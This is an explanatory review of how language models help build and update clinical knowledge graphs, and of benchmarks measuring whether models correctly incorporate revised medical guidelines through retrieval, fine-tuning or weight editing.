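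1. A publication advises doctors to give Xiao'er Jinqiao Granules to children with influenza and wind-heat invading the exterior.
2. The team divides the publication into short passages and labels this one P12-U7, which identifies the publication and the place in it.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-Flash, receives the passage and a list of permitted kinds of concept and relation. It returns the triple "wind-heat invading the exterior – recommended medicine – Xiao'er Jinqiao Granules", with the label.
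4. A reviewer compares the triple with the passage and accepts, corrects or rejects it.
5. The team replaces synonyms with standard terms, so that facts about "wind-heat syndrome" from another paper join the same concept.
6. A doctor asks what to give a child with this syndrome. The model identifies the syndrome and the kind of question.
7. The software runs a prewritten query for that kind of question and retrieves the triple.
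8. The model writes an answer using only the retrieved facts and cites P12-U7. If the graph has no suitable fact, it has to say so.

The graph allows 23 kinds of concept and 38 kinds of relation. Without this fixed vocabulary, the model might record that one medicine "treats" a syndrome and a second "is suitable for" it, and a query for "treats" would miss the second medicine. But a fact that fits none of the 38 relations cannot enter the graph.

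Li and colleagues kept conflicting statements as separate facts, each with its source. *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* describes a liver disease graph that merges such statements. If several passages recommend the same drug for the same disease, the software averages their weights and keeps the strongest level of recommendation. Merging gives the model one clear fact, but it can hide disagreements between guidelines from the physician.

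### Building and testing the influenza graph

Li and colleagues searched seven databases up to September 2026 and included 142 publications, of which 113 were randomized trials and only three were clinical guidelines. They divided the publications into 1,294 passages. The graph has 19,671 links between 3,211 items. These items include the passages and publications as well as the medical concepts.

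Reviewers checked the concepts, relations and values in the model's output against the passages. The paper does not report how long this took or how many triples they rejected. *Construction and evaluation of the knowledge graph and large model question-answering system*, about a similar graph for a school of acupuncture, describes the kinds of error that reviewers found. The model sometimes confused main acupuncture points with auxiliary ones and missed points that belonged to larger combinations. A point recorded in the wrong role is easy to overlook because every term in the triple appears in the source.

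This kind of checking confirms that the graph matches the publications, but not that the medicines work. The influenza team also rated the guidelines and similar documents for quality and stored the ratings in the graph. The documents scored relatively well for clarity but lower for rigor of development.

To test the system, the team wrote 80 questions about choosing medicines, reasoning from evidence, finding sources and safety. DeepSeek-Flash answered each question once with the graph and once without it. Three specialists in traditional Chinese pediatrics rated the answers without knowing which was which:

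| | Model alone | Model with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| Completeness (0 to 5) | 2.42 | 3.11 |
| Answers with an unsupported statement (of 78) | 11 (14%) | 0 |

The graph helped, but the test was tilted in its favor because the team took the questions and reference answers from the same publications as the graph. In addition, 20 of the questions were about sources, which a model without the documents could hardly be expected to know. An average accuracy of 3.05 out of 5 is modest under these conditions.

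Finding no unsupported statements in 78 answers is a better result, although the true rate could still be nearly 4%. Part of the improvement may come from the instruction to answer only from the retrieved facts, because the model did not get this instruction when it was tested alone. A system can also avoid unsupported statements by declining to answer, but that doesn't help the doctor.

Five physicians then tried the system for 10 to 15 minutes each. Four reported finding both the publication and the passage behind an answer, and one found only the publication.

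### Updating without deleting

Li and colleagues also designed a way to update the graph. New publications would go through the same extraction process, and the team would compare each candidate fact with the existing graph. In this invented example, the graph already recommends medicine A for three days:

| A new publication states | Class | What happens after review |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine B also suits this syndrome | New | The team adds the fact |
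| Give medicine A for three days | Unchanged | The existing fact stays active |
| A revised guideline extends medicine A to five days | Modified | The five-day fact replaces the three-day fact, which becomes inactive |
| Another society advises against medicine A | Conflicting | A reviewer decides whether to keep both statements, each with its source |

Each fact in the graph would have a source, a period of validity and a link to any fact that replaced it. Each version would have a number and a cutoff date for evidence. A hospital could then find out what the system advised on the day of a patient's treatment, or return to an earlier version if an update introduced mistakes.

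Telling "modified" from "conflicting" takes judgment. Five days instead of three is a modification if the same society revised its guideline, but a conflict if another society disagrees. The scheme could also miss advice that a guideline withdraws by leaving it out. If a new edition no longer mentions medicine A, the model has no sentence to extract, and the old fact may stay active unless someone compares the two editions.

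The team has not tested any of this:

| Part of the system | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Extraction and manual checking | Used on all 1,294 passages, with no error rate reported |
| Answering questions | Tested on 80 questions |
| Tracing answers to their sources | Tried by five physicians, who reported their own success |
| Classifying updates, retiring facts and restoring old versions | Designed only |

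### DiagLink: correcting the graph during clinical work

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGLINK*, describe a system in which cases prompt the updates. A chatbot takes the patient's history, and a language model, GPT-4.1, suggests diagnoses. The system also looks for diseases close to the patient's symptoms in PrimeKG, an existing graph with about 17,000 diseases. A disease's score is the sum, over all the symptoms, of

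1 / (number of links between the disease and the symptom)

A disease linked directly to two symptoms and through a path of three links to a third scores 1 + 1 + 1/3, or about 2.3. Unlike INTERNIST-1, which used evoking strengths, this formula doesn't weight links by how strongly a finding suggests a disease, so a finding that proves a disease counts no more than one that barely suggests it. The language model then uses facts from the graph to rank the candidates from both sources, and shows the physician the top three. The physician can inspect the facts behind each one, edit the reasoning and reject any diagnosis.

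The system adds a candidate disease to a list for experts if it is missing from the graph, has never come up before, or has gone too long without review. The language model drafts a description of the disease, and an expert corrects and approves it. The model then turns the approved description into triples, which the expert can also edit.

In the influenza system, reviewers can compare each triple with a passage. DiagLink's draft comes from what the model learned in training, so the expert has to check it from memory or look up the facts. DiagLink also discards new triples that closely resemble existing ones. This prevents near-duplicates, but it could also discard a correction that differs from the old fact by only a word or number.

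For the user study, 12 volunteers played patients from British medical examination scenarios, and 12 physicians diagnosed them using three systems. One offered the same model and graph as separate tools, and another was DiagLink with its suggestions hidden until the physician asked for them:

| | Separate tools | DiagLink | DiagLink, suggestions hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis (of 12) | 7 | 9 | 10 |
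| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time | 18.6 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The differences in accuracy come from only a few cases. The time saving is large, but much of it probably comes from the chatbot, since physicians with separate tools had to take the history themselves by typing messages. Zhou and colleagues conclude that seeing the suggestions first did not noticeably bias the physicians, but 12 cases are too few to rule out bias.

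In the one case that DiagLink's physician missed, the patient's lungs had been damaged by an antibiotic whose name she could not remember. DiagLink suggested three other causes of lung scarring, and the physician submitted the same three. The system had also recommended checking the name of the antibiotic, which could have led to the right answer later. Overall, the physicians were good at recognizing wrong suggestions, giving correct diagnoses an average trust rating of 81 out of 100 and incorrect ones 30.

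One of the two medical experts interviewed recommended connecting the graph more closely to existing sources of medical knowledge, to improve updates and reduce the burden on experts. Zhou and colleagues expect that burden to fall as experts review more diseases. But reviews also go out of date. If a hospital regularly sees 1,000 diseases and wants each one reviewed every year, its experts will have to review about 19 a week. The study did not test how updates affect diagnosis over time.

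### Profiles of rare diseases

Language models can also draft whole disease profiles, each of which took INTERNIST-1's volunteers weeks. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) had four models write profiles of 1,320 rare diseases. The US National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) already had expert-written reports on all of them.

Two clinical experts from the research team compared the models' profiles with NORD's reports on four diseases: Behçet's syndrome, granulomatosis with polyangiitis, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and myasthenia gravis. They did not know who or what had written each text, and rated it from 1 to 5 on four measures:

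| Measure | Highest average ratings | NORD's position |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below both |
| Completeness | DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o3 | Last |
| Clinical usefulness | DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o3 | Last |
| Detail specific to the disease | DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o3 | Last |

The raters' agreement was .644 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters found that NORD's report on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause, relied on outdated guidelines and confused the disease with scarring caused by drugs or radiation. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4's profile presented tests that are not available in clinics as a routine part of diagnosis.

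Four diseases are a small sample, and all four are better known than most rare diseases, so the models had plenty of text to learn from. DeepSeek R1 was among the most accurate models, although it had no web search. It gave no references, so a maintainer who doubted one of its statements would have no source to check.

A profile that reads well may still perform poorly when a program uses it. Yan and colleagues used the profiles to distinguish patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from patients with other lung diseases. With o3's profile, a random patient with the disease ranked above one without it 71–73% of the time, compared with over 80% for each of the other profiles. The researchers suggest that o3's list of symptoms lacked key terms for lung scarring. On the harder task of separating confirmed from suspected cases, however, o3's profile did best on average.

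In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six older models for the main features of 10,892 rare diseases and compared the answers with expert-curated lists. They scored each answer by dividing the number of features it shared with the expert list by the number of distinct features across the two lists. For example, two lists of 15 features with two in common score 2/28, or .07. The median score was below .10 for every model.

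When Groza and colleagues used the models' lists to rank diseases for about 8,000 patients, the results were still close to those from the curated lists. Many of the models' terms were related to the curated ones without matching exactly, and some may have been valid findings that the curators had missed, so a low overlap can't be read as an error rate. A reviewer would have to examine many differences to find out which list was right. Groza and colleagues recommend using the models' output alongside expert curation, not in place of it.

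### What review costs and what it misses

The models in Yan and colleagues' study averaged 88 to 145 seconds per profile, so one model could draft all 1,320 in 32 to 53 hours. If a clinician then spent an hour checking each profile, the review would take 33 working weeks. Yan and colleagues avoid most of this work by having experts review only a sample of profiles and important changes. In their study, experts reviewed four of the 1,320 diseases.

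The best measurements of review time come from a similar task, extracting data from published studies. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds per study. Adding human review brought the total to just under 14 minutes, nearly all of it spent on review. This was 22 minutes faster than extraction by people alone.

Other time savings were smaller. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers needed 83.3 seconds per item with a model's draft and 113.9 without it, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 85% with the draft. A randomized trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found average times of 27.5 minutes with a model's help and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 100% either way, on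 only 20 extracted items.

A reviewer who checks only the draft can catch false statements but will miss omissions. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a study of health economics research, found that 72.9% of AI-assisted extractions were accurate, 13.4% were incorrect, 5.3% were incomplete and 7.9% were missing. At these rates, for every 1,000 facts, a reviewer who corrected 90% of the incorrect and incomplete ones would still leave about 19 of them, along with all 79 omissions.

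Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose a safer arrangement in which one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and another person compares the results. If the tool leaves something out, the human version will often include it. This saves less time than checking a draft, because somebody still has to read the whole source. In their test of two tools, 4% of the extracted data was made up, so the comparison would also help catch false statements.

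Automatic checks can reduce clinicians' work but cannot replace their review. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* describes a second language model that checks whether the draft has enough triples, fits the permitted vocabulary and has support in the source. This second model could miss errors for the same reasons that the first model made them. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease*, scored triples for plausibility, compatible concept types and connection to established knowledge. Their method does not detect outdated or contradictory facts, and they did not compare its scores with experts' judgments.

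None of these projects measured how often clinicians approve a false triple. A team could measure this by planting errors in the drafts. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, they might also be missing about a fifth of the real ones, if those were equally hard to spot. To measure how often reviewers notice omissions, the team would also have to delete some correct facts from the drafts.

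## ChronoEvo: whether language models follow revised guidelines

A maintainer can mark an old recommendation in a knowledge graph as inactive, but a language model's weights contain no such entry. Developers have to change the model's advice less directly and then test whether the change worked. ChronoEvo is a set of 1,709 revised guideline recommendations made for such tests. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the relevant evidence from each new guideline. The best model's answers still did not fully reflect the revision 22% of the time.

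### Four ways to change a model's advice

| Method | What developers do | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Train it on text that includes the revised guideline | All the weights | It is expensive, and the text still contains the old advice |
| Fine-tuning | Continue training on examples of the new advice | Many weights, slightly | The new answer may not carry over to patient cases |
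| Weight editing | Calculate a change to a few chosen weights | One or a few weight matrices | Related answers may stay the same |
| Retrieval | Give the model the current text with each question | No weights | The search may find the wrong text, or the model may use only part of it |

Few organizations besides AI companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. A hospital can instead pay for fine-tuning, edit a model it runs on its own computers, or give a model current text.

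### What newly trained models retain

A model trained after a guideline changes has usually also learned from text written before the change. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested which advice such models give. They collected successive guidelines from the same societies and used language models to extract the recommendations that had changed. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each naming a society and a year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I do not know".

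One question is about a 45-year-old Korean woman with diabetes, a fatty liver, a large waist and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. Korea's 2022 obesity guideline required a BMI of at least 25, so she did not have obesity. The 2024 guideline also takes waist size or body fat into account, and by that standard she does.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 70.7% of its answers and the outdated one in 15.1%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the end of a model's training data. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer guidelines appear less often in training text. If so, even a newly trained model will be least accurate on the newest guidelines.

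The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the outdated recommendation became the right answer. Physicians need to know outdated recommendations to judge whether a past treatment was appropriate at the time. GPT-5 answered 79.7% of the current questions correctly but only 37.7% of the historical ones.

Guan and colleagues suspect that models forget old guidance during training, but the questions may explain part of the difference. In one sample question, the current recommendation is also the longest and most thorough option. A model that favored such options would do well on the current questions and badly on the historical ones without knowing either guideline.

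Another ChronoEvo test avoids this problem. For guidelines with exactly two versions, it checks whether a model agrees with the old statement and with the new one as of each year from 2000 to 2026. The answers should switch once, in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases and followed no consistent pattern in 78.2%. The percentages imply a sample of only about 55 cases, but such a large imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance.

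### Fine-tuning on revised guidelines

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested whether the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google could replace specific answers. They collected 125 guideline changes and trained each model on 50 that it did not already follow. They then repeated the training questions and also tested the same knowledge in short patient cases:

| Model | Training questions answered correctly | Patient cases answered correctly |
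|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

In one example, the recommended age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. After training, GPT-4o gave the new age when asked for it directly. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. A hospital that tested only the direct question would have concluded that the update had worked.

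All five models are now old, and the Gemini results may reflect Google's training service more than the models. The experiment still shows why developers should test an update on patient cases as well as on the guideline sentence that changed.

Ripple-down rules help pathologists by showing them two cases side by side, and a similar contrast might help a model learn. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on recommendations from American cancer guidelines. Each training item contrasted the current recommendation with a different answer the model had given before training.

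The researchers presented this material in four question formats. In one of them, extended matching, several related patients share a single list of possible answers. They tested the results on 1,992 cancer-staging cases, and used HealthBench Professional to check whether the model had kept its general medical ability:

| Update to Qwen3-4B | Correct staging answers | HealthBench Professional score |
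|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | .247 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching | 64.8% | .263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answers | 62.7% | .253 |
| Fine-tuning, multiple selection | 61.7% | .243 |
| Fine-tuning, filling in blanks | 61.5% | .237 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | .177 |
| Weight editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | .087 |

All four formats improved staging, but the experiment cannot show whether contrasting old and new answers helped. Every format included both answers, so there was no comparison with training on the new recommendation alone. Also, the "old" answers were the model's own mistakes, which may not have come from an earlier guideline.

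The study does support the idea that grouping related patients helps a little. Extended matching items contained 2.7 patients on average, so the model was given more cases in that format. When the researchers expanded the other formats to match, extended matching still led the next best format by 1.4 percentage points, down from 2.1.

The staging test also provides little evidence about whether models replace old rules, because an earlier staging rule would have given a different answer in only 2.5% of the cases, about 50 patients. The model trained with extended matching got about three more of these cases right than the original model.

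An outdated test can make a successful update look like a failure. Huang and colleagues had experts check an older benchmark and found that only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions still agreed with current guidelines. Every updated version of Qwen3-4B scored lower on these questions than the original model. On the liver cancer questions, 92.2% of which still agreed with guidelines, extended matching raised accuracy from 63.1% to 82.1%.

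### Editing chosen weights

Weight editing aims to change one fact in a model without changing others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the name "Space Needle" so that the model was likely to get the city wrong, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last part of the name, had a strong effect.

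They concluded that a weight matrix in these layers works like a lookup table. The model multiplies the matrix *W* by a list of numbers that represents the subject, the key *k*. The result is another list, the value *v*, which represents what the model has learned about the subject. Their editing method, ROME, finds a value that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the same key produces it. *CaseEdit* (2025) gives a simplified formula for the change:

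Δ*W* = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Here *v* is the new value and *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row. This is a rank-one change, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025). The full version of ROME also adjusts the change to disturb other facts as little as possible.

In an invented example, *W* has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the key for "RSV vaccine" is (1, 2). Multiplying *W* by the key gives (5, 5), the value for "from age 60". To change this to (10, 5), the value for "from age 75", the formula adds (1, 2) to the first row of *W* and nothing to the second. The rows are now (4, 3) and (1, 2), and the same key gives (10, 5).

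The effect on other answers depends on their keys. If a question about a healthy 72-year-old reaches the matrix with the key (2, −1), the addition changes the result by 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so the model still applies the age from the old guideline. The result for an unrelated fact with the key (1, 1) unintentionally changes by 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but the same arithmetic applies.

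*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "ripple effect" for the other facts that should change after an edit. For example, if the footballer Messi joins a new team, the league he plays in may change too. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that take two steps, such as recalling the vaccination age and then comparing it with the patient's. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), such failures occur because facts stored in similar weights tend to change together, whether or not they are logically related.

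ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of edited facts in one of Meng and colleagues' tests of general knowledge. Medical questions proved much harder. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited small models to correct exam questions that they had answered wrongly. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited questions answered correctly | 32.7% | 43.9% |
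| New patient scenarios answered correctly | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| Other answers that stayed correct | 61.6% | 86.7% |

AlphaEdit, a newer method, had the best average of the six methods tested on this set. It still corrected fewer than half of the mistakes and made about one in eight previously correct answers wrong, which is too unreliable for drug warnings in a hospital.

### Giving the model the revised text

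Retrieval leaves the weights alone, but the model still has to use the text correctly. Zeng and colleagues isolated this step by supplying the right evidence themselves. They built ChronoEvo from the guideline sequences that Guan and colleagues had collected:

1. GPT-5 identified which guidelines directly revised an earlier version.
2. For 379 pairs with both full texts available, GPT-5 extracted 1,849 recommendations that seemed to have changed in a clinically important way.
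3. In a separate pass, GPT-5 compared each change with both guidelines and kept 1,709. They came from 275 guideline lineages, each lineage being the successive versions of one guideline.

GPT-5 also sorted the revisions into 12 kinds. The largest group (541) added a new recommendation in the later guideline. Other revisions changed a diagnosis (177), a procedure (164), a dose or schedule (152), the strength or certainty of a recommendation (149), a threshold (116) or monitoring (76). Some extended a recommendation to more patients (104) or restricted it to fewer (65). The rest removed a recommendation (75), replaced it (73) or fitted no other category (17).

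The researchers prepared each task in three versions:

| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | The clinical topic |
| Prior-only | The topic and the old recommendation, with its year |
| Full-evidence | The topic, the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, with both years |

In the full-evidence condition, the model had to update the old recommendation. GPT-5 then compared the model's answer with the new recommendation and gave three yes-or-no scores. An answer recognized the revision if it reflected the main direction or meaning of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation, and it fully incorporated the revision if it included every clinically important part.

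The Korean obesity guideline shows how an update can be partial. It now tells physicians to confirm excess fat with another measurement besides BMI, and then to check for organ damage, metabolic problems or limited function. Invented answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm excess fat with a waist or body-fat measurement as well as BMI, then check for organ, metabolic or functional problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
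| Confirm excess fat with a waist or body-fat measurement as well as BMI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure the waist too, but diagnose obesity only if BMI is at least 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Diagnose obesity if BMI is at least 25 | No | No | No |

The third answer mentions the new measurement but keeps the old threshold, so the woman with a BMI of 24.2 would go undiagnosed.

### Recognized but incomplete

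These are the results for six of the 14 models:

| Model | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, gave clinically incorrect advice in 8.4% of its answers. At that rate, a system that needs one revision a week would receive about four wrong updates a year. MedGemma, which was trained on medical text, did no better than Phi-4, a general model.

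Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of the replaced recommendations but fully incorporated only 41.1%, the lowest rate among the 12 kinds of change. It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, the highest rate, perhaps because they require less new content. With only 73 replacements and 75 removals, these rates are imprecise, and the overall variation among the kinds of change could be due to chance.

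Outdated advice accounted for a minority of the failures. Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 5.9% kept outdated content and 41.5% were incomplete.

This helps to explain why changing the instructions had little effect, since an instruction to prefer the new guideline doesn't identify the details a model has missed. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation, outdated content fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance.

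### How much the scores can bear

Two physicians, an orthopedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, checked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 277 (92.3%) recognized the revision, 238 (79.3%) were clinically correct and 156 (52.0%) fully incorporated the revision. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient on full incorporation, passing 57.3% of the same answers. The physicians' figures do not apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample overrepresents some kinds of case, such as replacements. But they make it unlikely that the gap between recognition and full incorporation comes from using a language model as the grader.

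Full incorporation is a strict standard because every important part of a recommendation has to be present. Of the 144 answers that the physicians called incomplete, 61 were clinically incorrect and 83 gave acceptable advice but left something out. Clinical correctness therefore better indicates how often a model's advice would be wrong. Qwen3-4B was also less likely to incorporate longer recommendations fully, as expected under this standard. The instructions were to answer concisely, which makes omissions more likely. Zeng and colleagues did not give physicians the same task, so nobody knows how many would have met the standard.

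Some omissions may come from the benchmark. GPT-5 checked each extracted recommendation against the whole guideline, but the models received only selected evidence from the guideline and could not be expected to supply details missing from it. The two physicians worked from the extracted recommendations and evidence, and no expert checked all 1,709 revisions against the original documents.

The results also do not cover the newest systems, since Zeng and colleagues tested no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors, because the GPT-5.6 models did much better than the smaller open ones. Zeng and colleagues report the three scores only for the full-evidence condition, so the study does not show how much the new evidence improved them.

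### Finding the right text

A working system has to find the revised guideline before it can apply it. Guan and colleagues gave two models access to search tools and repeated their questions:

| Model and search system | Current questions correct | Historical questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
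| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

Search helped most with historical questions, but even at its best, GPT-5 still answered half of them wrong. In one failure, about follow-up for a rare digestive tumor, the system retrieved the correct guideline along with several other documents. Guan and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to conflicting information in these documents, although a single case cannot establish the cause.

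A hospital could avoid some of these conflicts by limiting the search to guidelines its staff have approved. Someone would then have to remove each old edition from the search when its replacement appeared, and keep a dated copy for questions about past treatment.
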